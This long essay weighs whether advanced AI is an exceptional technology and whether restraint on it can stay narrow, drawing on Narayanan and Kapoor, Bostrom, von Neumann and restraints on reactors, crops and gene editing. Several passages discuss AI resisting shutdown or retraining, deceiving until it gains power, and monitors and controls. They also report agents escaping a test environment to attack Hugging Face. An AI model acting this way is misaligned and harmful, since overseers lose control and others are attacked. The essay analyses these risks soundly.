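**People might not be able to correct a mistake with advanced AI.** Car makers learned from crashes, and no crash killed enough people to stop them from trying again. Suppose that engineers must see five serious failures before they know how to make a technology safe. If each failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unrecoverable, they get through all five 99.5 percent of the time, but if the chance is 1 in 10, that falls to 59 percent (0.9⁵).

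Some mistakes with nuclear weapons and pathogens, as with AI, cannot be undone. Nobody can recall a missile after launch or a contagious virus after it has spread, though people could survive a single accident with most weapons and most viruses. An AI system that could prevent people from switching it off or retraining it would be beyond correction. Building such a system would be a transition risk, and later care could not make up for it.

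**The system pursues goals.** People steer cars and choose the targets of warheads. A virus has no goals, but it can evolve to get round a vaccine. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps, works out for itself how to reach a goal and may choose steps its developers never considered. Staying switched on is a useful step towards almost any goal. A flood wall only has to be high enough, but a defence against an AI agent, like a prison, has to withstand deliberate attempts to get past it.

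**AI could replace human judgement in nearly every field.** Engines replaced muscle, and people moved to work that needed brains. In *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum user wonders what would be left for people once machines do the brain work too. This affects safety as well as jobs. When cars kill people, engineers, inspectors, judges and voters use their own judgement to work out what went wrong and respond. Advanced AI could do most of their work, and organisations might hand it over because AI is cheaper. An AI system could then end up inspecting its own mistakes. This is probably the clearest difference between AI and the other three technologies, although people could choose to keep doing the inspections themselves.

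**It may improve faster than institutions adapt.** Institutions can fall behind even a technology that isn't intelligent, as they did with nuclear weapons. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. Unlike bombs, AI systems can help build better AI systems. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues expected this to become a self-reinforcing loop, known as recursive self-improvement, within two to ten years.

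| Feature | Cars | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One failure could be beyond repair | No | Yes, in a large war | Yes, if deadly and contagious enough | Yes, if it can resist correction |
| Finds its own way to a goal | No | No | No, but it evolves | Yes |
| Could replace human judgement in nearly every field | No | No | No | Yes |
| Could outrun institutions | For a few decades | Yes | Yes, an outbreak takes weeks | Probably, but people dispute this |

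AI therefore shares its most frightening features with the two technologies that governments already restrict, and it has two more that almost no other technology has. A printing press, Cowen's example, has at most the last one. Like cars, AI is also useful to almost everybody, which the table leaves out. Restricting it would deprive people of much more than restricting nuclear weapons does.

The entries for AI describe systems that may not exist yet, and sceptics doubt several of them.

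### The case that AI is normal

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case against treating AI as an exception. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but slowly and under human control. They expect AI to keep getting more capable, but argue that its effects depend on much more than capability.

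A new AI method has to be turned into a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work to use it. Both stages take time. Factories saw little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, because owners had to redesign whole buildings and retrain their staff to benefit from electric motors. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had partly been detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

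Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI without making it share human values. They argue that control depends on how much power a system has, which people can limit however capable it is. They suggest audits, constant monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each system access only to what its task requires. They expect that a robot that robbed a shop because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly would never be put in charge of anything important. A system might behave well only until it had power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem. Testers can examine a model's inner workings and use other AI systems to help.

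Third, they argue that ordinary safety practice has dealt with reckless competition before. Steamboat companies and meatpackers cut corners on safety until regulators made carelessness expensive. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They think AI accidents are better compared to those of nuclear power than to nuclear weapons. A badly run reactor mostly harms the country that built it, so countries had no reason to neglect safety to get ahead of each other.

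That comparison works for many uses of AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, which they think needs separate study. The comparison also leaves out accidents that affect other countries. Fallout from Chernobyl spread across much of Europe, and a software agent can cross a border far more easily.

### Where the critics disagree

Alexander and his colleagues reply that Narayanan and Kapoor have looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions. In a September 2025 guide to their position, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey that also found that most doctors used AI, but that included software for transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion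 on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

The surveys probably measured different things. In any case, doctors aren't the users who matter most for the risk of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project is mainly concerned with AI developers, governments and armed forces. A hospital might take twenty years to trust a new system, but a developer can use it for AI research as soon as it is ready. If the danger comes from AI speeding up its own development, slow adoption by hospitals doesn't reduce it.

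The two sides also interpret self-driving cars differently. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the two decades these cars took to develop show how the real world limits the speed of learning. Alexander's team observes that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The cars may have taken so long because present AI learns inefficiently from experience, a weakness that future systems might not share. Some of the delay would remain, because regulators would still want a long safety record before allowing the cars on the road.

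Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about self-improvement, which they barely mention in their original essay. They explain in the guide that a system can't remove most of the limits on its power by improving its own design. For example, it would still have to wait for a drug trial to finish, and a law may require a human signature. They also judged, more than a year ago, that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement arrives. Elsewhere in the guide, they add that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

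The critics agree that audits and monitoring are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people, but they worry about later systems. Ordinary computer security assumes that attackers have limited means and that the defender's own software, such as a spam filter, isn't helping them. Spy agencies can't assume this. However well they keep outsiders out, they still have to find out whether their own staff work for a foreign power. If AI systems become as capable as a hostile intelligence service, developers will need a way to know whose side the systems are on. Much of the dispute about control therefore depends on how capable AI will become.

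Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (disaster from an AI system that acts against its makers' intentions) a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might establish this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. They don't think governments should restrict people's freedom because of such poorly supported probabilities. Alexander's team replies that estimates of nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't count as speculative, have a similar problem. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16 percent and another quarter above 40 percent.

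The asteroid is an awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor, since nobody thought astronomers should ignore it just because the risk might turn out to be zero. If research can show whether advanced AI is safe, that is a good reason to finish the research before building the AI. Their objection to coercive policy is more persuasive, because a government that bans an activity owes people a justification that doesn't depend on a guess.

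Believing that AI is exceptional doesn't commit anyone to restraint either. In *AI is not normal technology*, another critic argues that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier inventions. But the critic thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, because if AI is abnormal, it is even more dangerous for Western countries to slow down their defences while adversaries speed up.

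In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists this as an indication of loss of control. The incident also counts against the idea that risk arises only once customers are using a system. However, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls it a "normal accident", a term for the failures that complicated technologies of any kind tend to produce.

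### Attackers don't wait for adoption

Earlier in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI is changing the economy slowly but thinks it is abnormal because even its developers don't know what dangerous abilities a new model will have. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say that slow adoption was never their answer to deliberate misuse. A criminal can use a dangerous tool without the kind of reorganization that slows adoption in a factory.

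Narayanan and Kapoor propose strengthening defences, which they call resilience. For years, programs that anyone can download have been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Defenders used them too, and had the advantage of full access to their own systems. The transition was rough, and for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping websites. Schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that to improve without money and planning.

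They doubt that governments could control AI the way they control nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to guard. They think AI has no such bottleneck, because the methods are well known and freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. But training a leading model requires enormous numbers of chips from very few suppliers, so their objection applies better to stopping the spread of existing abilities than to stopping the development of new ones.

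### When the danger is knowledge

If AI is dangerous mainly because people could misuse it, the distinction between AI and other technologies is harder to defend. An AI system that helps a terrorist design a virus is dangerous because it provides destructive knowledge, which people could also get from a human scientist or a better laboratory instrument.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by running an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need materials that are very hard to get, but people didn't know this before they did the physics.

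The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from secretly doing harm, there is no effective world authority, and people's motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy everything if they could. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

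Suppose that 1,000 people have the skill and equipment to start a catastrophe, and each has a one in a million chance of doing so in any year. The yearly risk is about 0.1 percent. If a million people can do it, the risk becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 percent

In this example, the technology has become easier to use, and that alone makes catastrophe within a few years almost certain, even though nobody has become more malicious.

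Nielsen calls such a technology a "recipe for ruin", meaning simple and cheap instructions that a small group of ordinary people could follow to do catastrophic damage. He doesn't know of one today, but he thinks people will probably discover some if science continues under present institutions, and that superintelligent AI would greatly speed this up. He acknowledges that this is an intuition. He suspects that physicists and chemists share it more often than economists do because they have a better sense of what undiscovered possibilities matter might hold, though they may just be more impressed by physics.

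He gives several reasons for not having a more detailed argument. Any route to catastrophe that someone can describe today didn't take superhuman intelligence to find, so it is little evidence of what AI would add. Anyone who knew of a good route would also be wise not to publish it. These are reasonable excuses, but they leave a sceptic with very little to examine.

Nielsen also gives the best evidence against his own view. Violence between people has declined over the past four centuries, even though science has given individuals much more power. Better laws, norms and institutions have so far more than made up for better weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor give a further reason for hope in the case of pathogens. A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and governments can intervene at each of those stages whether or not the attacker used AI.

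### Drawing the line around a class

If Bostrom and Nielsen are right, the technologies to worry about are those that reduce the number of people needed to cause a catastrophe, or that speed up the discovery of other such technologies. These include advanced AI, some research on pathogens, and perhaps cheap machines for making DNA. Anyone who supports pausing AI for this reason should also support some limits on that research and those machines. This doesn't follow for people who mainly fear losing control of AI, because DNA machines don't pose that risk.

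AI is still a special case. Nielsen writes that if superintelligence were not on the horizon, he would probably leave his broader concern to future generations. On his view, restraining AI would therefore gain time but not remove the danger, because human scientists could find the same recipes more slowly.

This is far from opposing technology in general. Whether a recipe is ruinous depends on what else exists when someone discovers it. A virus that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune, so vaccines can prevent an attack from becoming a catastrophe. Broad opposition to technology would slow the development of defences as well as dangers. Nielsen wants faster safety work, including kinds that no company can profit from. Bostrom thought that stopping all technological development was unrealistic, and that it would give up so much that it might itself amount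 to an existential catastrophe.

The alternatives are unpleasant too. Bostrom's other remedies include policing so thorough that almost nobody could do harm in secret, and much stronger global government, but either could help a tyrant. Nielsen accepts that some recipes might be impossible to defend against, and that the only protection would then be suppressing the branch of science that leads to them.

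That would require knowing which branch to suppress, and von Neumann's doubt about separating dangerous uses from the rest applies here too. Someone in 1930 who wanted to prevent atomic bombs without opposing physics would have struggled to choose which experiments to stop. The chemists who discovered fission were not looking for a weapon, and research on radioactivity also led to cancer treatments. Even during the Second World War, Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that the bomb would never go off. Advanced AI is easier to identify in advance because several companies have announced that they are trying to build it.

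## Whether restraint on one technology spreads to others

People might be able to identify advanced AI and still be unable to hold it back without holding back other technology too. Von Neumann (1955) argued in *Can we survive technology?* that nobody can hold back any one technology for long without holding back others. He had helped to develop nuclear weapons and computers, and he thought technology was outgrowing the planet. Earlier generations had absorbed faster transport and bigger weapons by operating over larger areas, but by 1955 those areas were nearly as large as the Earth.

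He called banning especially dangerous technologies a "pseudosolution". He argued that technologies and the sciences behind them are so intertwined that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would be enough. He also thought useful and harmful techniques were too closely related for anyone to separate. He cited military secrecy as evidence. Governments had worked hard to keep classified science apart from open science, but each separation lasted perhaps five years. He expected a division between useful and harmful subjects to break down within a decade.

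His other reasons were political. A harmful technique often has military uses, so countries would be tempted to break a ban on it. Enforcing the ban worldwide would require a strong authority, which could exist only if countries had already settled their conflicts. He also thought people would accept such a ban only after the disasters they feared had happened.

Von Neumann hoped countries would give up war, and otherwise expected people to get by on a long series of small, correct decisions. He didn't want to end technological progress. Kaczynski started from a similar premise but concluded that it should end.

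The forum post *Can we survive technology by John von Neumann* interprets von Neumann's essay as claiming that differential technological development is doomed, and disagrees. Von Neumann's figures leave some room for this approach. Clancy replies that several years of separation could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society. Someone who expects advanced AI in five years would greatly value having another five.

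If von Neumann was right about intertwined technologies, a restraint should either fail within about ten years or drag neighbouring fields down with it.

### A single dial

The political version of the claim is about public debate. In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears AI but likes most other technology, tried to explain why Cowen and Andreessen had made arguments about AI that he found bizarrely poor. He guessed that they and others think the public can't support progress in general while making exceptions. On this theory, society has a single "Dial of Progress" for how freely people can build things, from houses and power stations to AI models. A warning about AI turns the dial down for all of them, whatever the speaker intended, so it makes sense to cheer for progress everywhere.

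This was Mowshowitz's guess about other people's reasons. His best evidence was a March 2020 exchange between Hanson and Cowen. Hanson proposed letting small groups choose to catch covid while staying isolated. Cowen answered that in practice this would amount to letting the virus spread, because "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent".

Mowshowitz thinks the theory is incomplete but partly true. In the pandemic, most people came to support or oppose restrictions in general, yet those who cared about the details still won some sensible distinctions, such as between indoor and outdoor gatherings. If he controlled the dial, he would turn it up as far as it was likely to go, even though AI might then kill everyone. He thinks people in a prosperous society would make better decisions about AI and be less desperate to have it. He also proposed a trade in which people worried about AI would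 campaign harder for housing, energy and medicine, and enthusiasts for progress would focus on those fields too instead of dismissing the danger from AI.

Some of his readers rejected the theory. One pointed out that countries had slowed nuclear power and genetic engineering without stopping everything else. This reader blamed the confusion of the pandemic on officials who said masks didn't work when they could have said masks were scarce and hospitals needed them most. If leaders assume the public can't follow a distinction, they stop making it, so the public never hears it. Another reader made a similar point, that the dial exists only as long as enough people behave as if it does.

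The first reader also argued that if people really can't restrain one technology without restraining them all, they should restrain them all, because otherwise they will eventually invent something that destroys them. Enthusiasts for technology therefore take a risk when they rely on the single-dial theory, because combined with a serious fear of AI, it leads to broad opposition to technology.

### Seven months without certain experiments

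In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that people have joined together from different sources. The first kind gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second put DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, into a form that bacteria could copy. They asked only for caution in joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, and they requested no limits on other research in molecular biology.

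The pause lasted about seven months, and scientists apparently kept to it. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal rules in 1976. For some of the riskier work, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that no more than one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

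Research in related areas barely slowed. Frederick Sanger published a fast method of reading DNA in 1977, Genentech and its partners made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and US regulators approved that insulin in 1982. But the scientists lost some control over which experiments were restricted. In July 1976, long after their pause had ended, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some recombinant DNA research at Harvard and MIT for about seven months. This is a small example of what the dial theory predicts, since a careful warning about a few experiments alarmed people about others.

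A seven-month pause doesn't refute von Neumann, who allowed for separations of about five years. The scientists also gave up little, because they expected to resume the work once they had agreed on precautions.

### Reactors

Restraints on nuclear power have lasted much longer. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes how these restraints differed between countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy shut all four of its plants by 1990. In a second referendum in 2011, 94 percent voted against building new ones. Germany started no new reactors after 1982 and closed its last ones in April 2023.

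The United States never banned reactors, but its regulators kept adding safety requirements, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. By 2023, the United States had completed or nearly completed only two reactors begun after 1978, while France was getting 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power.

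These restraints lasted for decades without a world authority to enforce them. Von Neumann's point about cheating hardly applied, because a country that gives up reactors doesn't make itself vulnerable to attack by a neighbour that keeps them.

Other sources of electricity grew. Between 2010 and 2022, natural gas rose from 24 to 40 percent of the supply in the United States, and wind from 2 to 10 percent. Doctors continued to use radioactive materials. They dropped the word "nuclear" from nuclear magnetic resonance imaging, now called MRI, largely because it frightened patients, but hospitals still bought the scanners.

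The restraint did spread from existing reactors to better ones. Industries normally learn to build more cheaply as they build more, and nuclear power did so until about 1970. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that building fewer plants and running fewer small experiments with new designs slowed progress in making reactors cheap and safe. People who feared the reactors of 1970 therefore made it harder to replace them with safer ones.

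Germany's nuclear closures seem to have been a mistake even though the restraint stayed within one industry. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of the country's nuclear capacity led to 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution and cost $3.4 billion a year in electricity production and climate damage. The benefit from avoiding accidents and nuclear waste was about $0.2 billion.

AI is now helping to weaken this restraint. In May 2025, the White House ordered a reform of the US nuclear regulator. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) links such changes to AI's demand for electricity and warns that governments may tolerate more radiation exposure. If so, enthusiasm for AI has reduced caution about nuclear power.

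### Crops and medicines

European rules on genetically modified crops depend more on how a breeder changed the plant than on what the change does. They cover a crop if people have altered its genes in a way that doesn't happen through mating or natural recombination. The rules exempt older methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that newer gene editing, which can make a single chosen change, isn't exempt.

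Between October 1998 and May 2004, the EU approved no new GM crops. It then resumed approvals, but since 2015 member countries have been able to ban growing an approved crop, and more than half have done so. In 2019, farmers planted about 190 million hectares of GM crops worldwide. The EU's share was roughly 110,000 hectares, or less than 0.1 percent, nearly all of it maize in Spain and Portugal.

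The same countries have accepted related technology. European farmers feed their animals imported GM soya, and the Danish company Novo Nordisk has made insulin with modified yeast since the late 1980s. Europe has held back GM farming for more than 25 years while using GM medicines.

But the rules also covered some things that their supporters had little reason to fear, such as gene-edited plants and some covid vaccines. In 2023, the European Commission proposed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants. Some covid vaccines use modified viruses, so a clinical trial could also require approval under the GM rules, which varied between countries. In July 2020, within months of the start of the pandemic, the EU suspended part of this procedure for covid treatments and vaccines. This is the sort of entanglement von Neumann had in mind, since these products used the same technique as the ones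 people feared. The EU's exemption is an example of how people can deal with it.

Hostility to GM food doesn't seem to have turned Europeans against science. *A four-level model of political polarization over science* found high overall trust in science in ten European countries, although trust in the safety of GM food was among the lowest of any topic it covered. Overall trust might have been higher still without the long dispute over GM crops, but people in these countries don't take the same view of every technology.

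### Inherited changes

The ban on heritable human genome editing allows doctors to edit a patient's blood cells, because the patient's children won't inherit the changes, but not to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A 1997 European convention includes this rule, and since late 2015 Congress has barred the US drug regulator from considering applications to start such pregnancies. In a 2020 survey of national policies, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing, some with exceptions, and none that clearly allowed it.

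One scientist, He Jiankui, is known to have broken the rule. In 2018, he announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls in China, and a third child from an edited embryo was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Europe has had the rule for nearly 30 years, but few people could have tried to break it until researchers developed the editing tool CRISPR in 2012. The rule has therefore faced a serious test for about 14 years, and the first known breach came after six.

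Gene-editing treatments that make changes patients can't pass on to their children have advanced quickly. In late 2023, British and US regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease in which doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, edit them with CRISPR and put them back. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with an editing drug designed for his own rare mutation. Using the same tool to make heritable changes is forbidden, so regulators have managed to separate dangerous uses of the tool from beneficial ones.

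They haven't separated the knowledge. He Jiankui used a tool that other scientists had developed for legitimate research, and each improvement in approved treatments will probably make heritable editing easier too. A weaker form of von Neumann's claim is more convincing: a restraint can leave neighbouring fields free to progress, but their progress makes the restraint harder to enforce.

The same applies to AI. If computing per dollar keeps growing by a factor of 1.49 each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $136 million in five years (1,000 / 1.49⁵), even without better training methods. A government that left chip-making alone would have to monitor more and more potential developers.

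### Cases chosen for how they ended

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group has investigated two cases besides nuclear power. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists GM crops and human genetic engineering as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

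One of the completed studies is about geoengineering, here meaning cooling the planet with reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts thinks this could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. Opponents have stopped even small experiments, partly by arguing that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but safety is difficult to show without experiments. Research in the rest of climate science continued. In 2006, the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, and the number of papers about it grew more than 20-fold over the next two years.

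The other study is about challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Ethics committees seldom approve them, and researchers carried out at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018. Yet the norm against challenge trials didn't stop other covid research, which included about 6,000 clinical trials.

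The group has doubts about its own cases, mainly because it isn't clear who would have profited. Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month earlier, and power companies don't make money from cleaner air. If nobody was strongly tempted, holding back was easy. AI companies do expect to profit, so they are likely to resist restraint more.

A project that collects successful restraints can't show how often restraint succeeds. The four cases above have a similar weakness, since people remember them because the restraint took hold for a time. Even if half of all restraints badly damaged neighbouring fields, four picked at random would all leave those fields mostly unharmed about one time in 16. As with the technologies behind AlexNet, only a sample chosen without regard to the outcome could show the real rate.

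The histories of reactors, crops and gene editing show that countries can restrict one technology for more than ten years while related ones flourish. A few such cases are enough to refute a claim that this never happens, but they don't show that a restraint on AI would be strong enough. AI Impacts observes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as worrying as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, a rule on AI could fail disastrously even with only one known breach in 14 years, which is quite a good record for gene editing.

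AI may also be harder to police. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. A participant in a forum discussion of past restraints said that none of them faced weak scientific agreement about the danger, massive economic costs and a need for fast worldwide coordination all at once. Another replied that scientists may still come to agree as evidence accumulates.

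### Whether people who fear AI also distrust science

The best surveys for testing the political version ask the same people about both AI and science. *Conditional Values* (2026) uses individual answers from many countries and finds that belief in the benefits of science and technology is the most consistent predictor of a favourable view of AI. So people who dislike AI tend to have less faith in science and technology generally.

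The connection is far from complete. The study tests its statistical model on pairs of people, one who views AI favourably and one who doesn't, and measures how often the model ranks them correctly. Without the question about science, the model would get about two more pairs in every hundred wrong. Removing any other single question would make less difference, although the loss may be small partly because other answers contain some of the same information. The link was weaker in some settings, and in one the estimate was negative, though imprecise. *Conditional Values* also points out that people can see AI as different from earlier technologies because they worry about surveillance, jobs or machines that act on their own.

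These results support a loose connection between attitudes to different technologies, but they don't show that opposition to AI spreads. People may form a general view of technology first and apply it to AI later. The dial theory instead requires that hearing about the dangers of AI makes a person less favourable towards vaccines or power plants. Testing that would require surveying the same people before and after they became worried about AI. Whether people view AI favourably is also a poor measure of whether they fear extinction, since many dislike AI because of jobs, cheating in schools or fake pictures.

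National averages are less informative, but they limit how closely concern about AI can match distrust of scientists. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In late 2024, it found that 76 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. If both figures hold at the same time, at least 26 percent of adults (50 + 76 − 100) are in both groups, so more than half of those who are mainly concerned about AI trust scientists.

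*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, distinguishes trust in scientists from the belief that science does good. It examines whether people think science can overcome almost any problem or merely replaces old problems with new ones. Someone could trust the scientists at an AI company to behave responsibly and still expect their work to go badly.

Research on genetics suggests that people tend to judge technologies separately. *Insights in ELSI in science and genetics 2024–2025*, an editorial on the field's ethical and social side, concludes that attitudes depend on the technology and the setting in which people encounter it. It describes a survey of nearly 5,000 US adults about genetic testing, genome editing, stem cells and mRNA vaccines. Specific moral and religious beliefs, including whether a person accepted evolution, predicted support better than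 general trust in institutions did.

Attitudes to different technologies may be more closely linked among organised campaigns than among the public. *The axis of US decline*, a commentary in favour of faster growth, complains that many of the environmental groups that object to AI and its data centres also oppose the small nuclear reactors that could power them. But American opposition to nuclear power goes back to the early 1960s, and the protests of that period helped to create groups such as Friends of the Earth, so their opposition to reactors can't have spread from opposition to AI. At most, groups that already opposed nuclear power have come to oppose AI as well.

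### Two camps that both like technology

Some of the people most worried about catastrophe are also enthusiastic about technology, so they fit the dial theory poorly. Many of them are longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. Their usual opponents in this argument belong to progress studies, a movement that investigates why science and living standards advance and how to make them advance faster.

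A longtermist colleague of Ord's wrote a summary of the disagreement, and Jason Crawford, a writer on the progress side, called it a good characterisation. According to the summary, both camps think the Industrial Revolution did people enormous good. People in progress studies worry most that this improvement is ending. Longtermists worry more about the next invention like the hydrogen bomb, and they find the other camp too optimistic about progress in general. People in progress studies tend to reply that the dangers aren't real or that we can do little about them except encourage innovation.

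Part of the dispute is about how long civilisation will last. Cowen has guessed, half joking, that it has another 600 or 700 years. After 500 years, an economy growing at 3 percent a year would be more than 100 times as rich as one growing at 2 percent, so on that view faster growth is worth some danger. Longtermists hope for a much longer future, and Christiano argued that physical limits will make the speed of today's growth hardly matter over that time. Hanson has calculated that ten thousand years of growth at the present rate would multiply the economy by 10²⁰⁰, while there are only about 10⁷⁰ atoms within a million light years.

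Crawford doesn't fit this explanation, because he too wants civilisation to last for millions or billions of years. He cares more about people alive now than about those who might exist later, and distrusts arguments that multiply a tiny probability by an enormous number of future lives. He also suspects greater wealth and knowledge may protect people better than slowing down. Another participant reported that Cowen accepts the importance of the far future but would rather improve institutions than agonise over philosophy. Cowen had also pointed to the risk that less cautious developers would take the lead in AI.

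The two camps agree most on practical questions. The same participant thought it hard to argue that a malaria vaccine would lead to superintelligence within twenty years, and suggested that both sides could support more immigration by skilled scientists. Crawford agrees that moral and social progress has fallen dangerously far behind material progress, and has some sympathy for the idea of developing protective technologies first. But he complains that after reading some of the longtermists' work, he still didn't know what they wanted anyone to do next.

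## Where proposals to restrain AI draw the line

Several documents now set out what people who fear AI want. Their proposals range from a worldwide ban with inspectors to a request for research on how to slow down, and none would have governments hold back technology in general. The dispute over whether a restriction can stay that narrow is older than these documents.

### Joy and Kurzweil

In the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked scientists to give up some lines of research altogether. He feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things by manipulating matter on the scale of atoms) because all three could produce things that copy themselves, so a single accident or attack might spread without limit. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. His remedy, which he called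 relinquishment, was "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

Joy had considered defences and rejected them. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous ones. Joy thought it might attack the biosphere itself. He expected the side effects of developing any such shield to be at least as dangerous as the technology it guarded against.

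Joy's main reason for hope was that the United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. American officials saw that the weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then easily copy them. Joy admitted that his three technologies would be harder to police. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, and radioactivity is easy to measure, whereas companies were developing robotics and genetic engineering to sell. Inspectors have to see more when forbidden work is hard to tell from permitted work, so he expected strong resistance from people who wanted to protect their privacy and trade secrets.

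The precedent is weaker than he made it sound. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

Joy approved of rice engineered to contain vitamin A, as long as its developers took proper care, and he kept writing software. But by the end of the essay he also questioned "the culture of perpetual economic growth" and suggested that there is a limit to people's material needs. A reader who agreed with him about three technologies could easily finish the essay with doubts about progress in general.

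The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied to Joy in *Promise + Peril* (2000) and in a letter to the magazine that had printed Joy's essay. In the letter, in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, he accepted that people should relinquish some things but said that he and Joy disagreed about the "granularity", or how much to relinquish at once. He thought that giving up all technology, as Kaczynski wanted, was neither desirable nor feasible. Giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology would not work either, he argued, because countless separate projects were making things smaller for different reasons. He expected a ban to drive the work underground and leave all the expertise with the least responsible people.

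Kurzweil preferred rules like those of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded. Its rules asked nanotechnologists not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. Kurzweil expected such rules to gain time for defensive technology, and he was somewhat reassured that programmers had controlled computer viruses without giving up computers. But he also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, so enforcing his restrictions might affect a great many people even though they would forbid very little.

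The philosopher Max More rejected even a limited version of Joy's idea in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*. He argued that countries had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although these are fairly easy to detect. He thought persuasion would never get six billion people to give up technologies many of them badly needed, and that adding force would turn a utopian fantasy into a "frightening dystopia".

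In MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected to Joy's confidence, calling it arrogant to suppose that human logic can anticipate what inventions will do. In an excerpt in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he adds that people can't even say whether cars have been good or bad on balance, after more than 50 years of using them.

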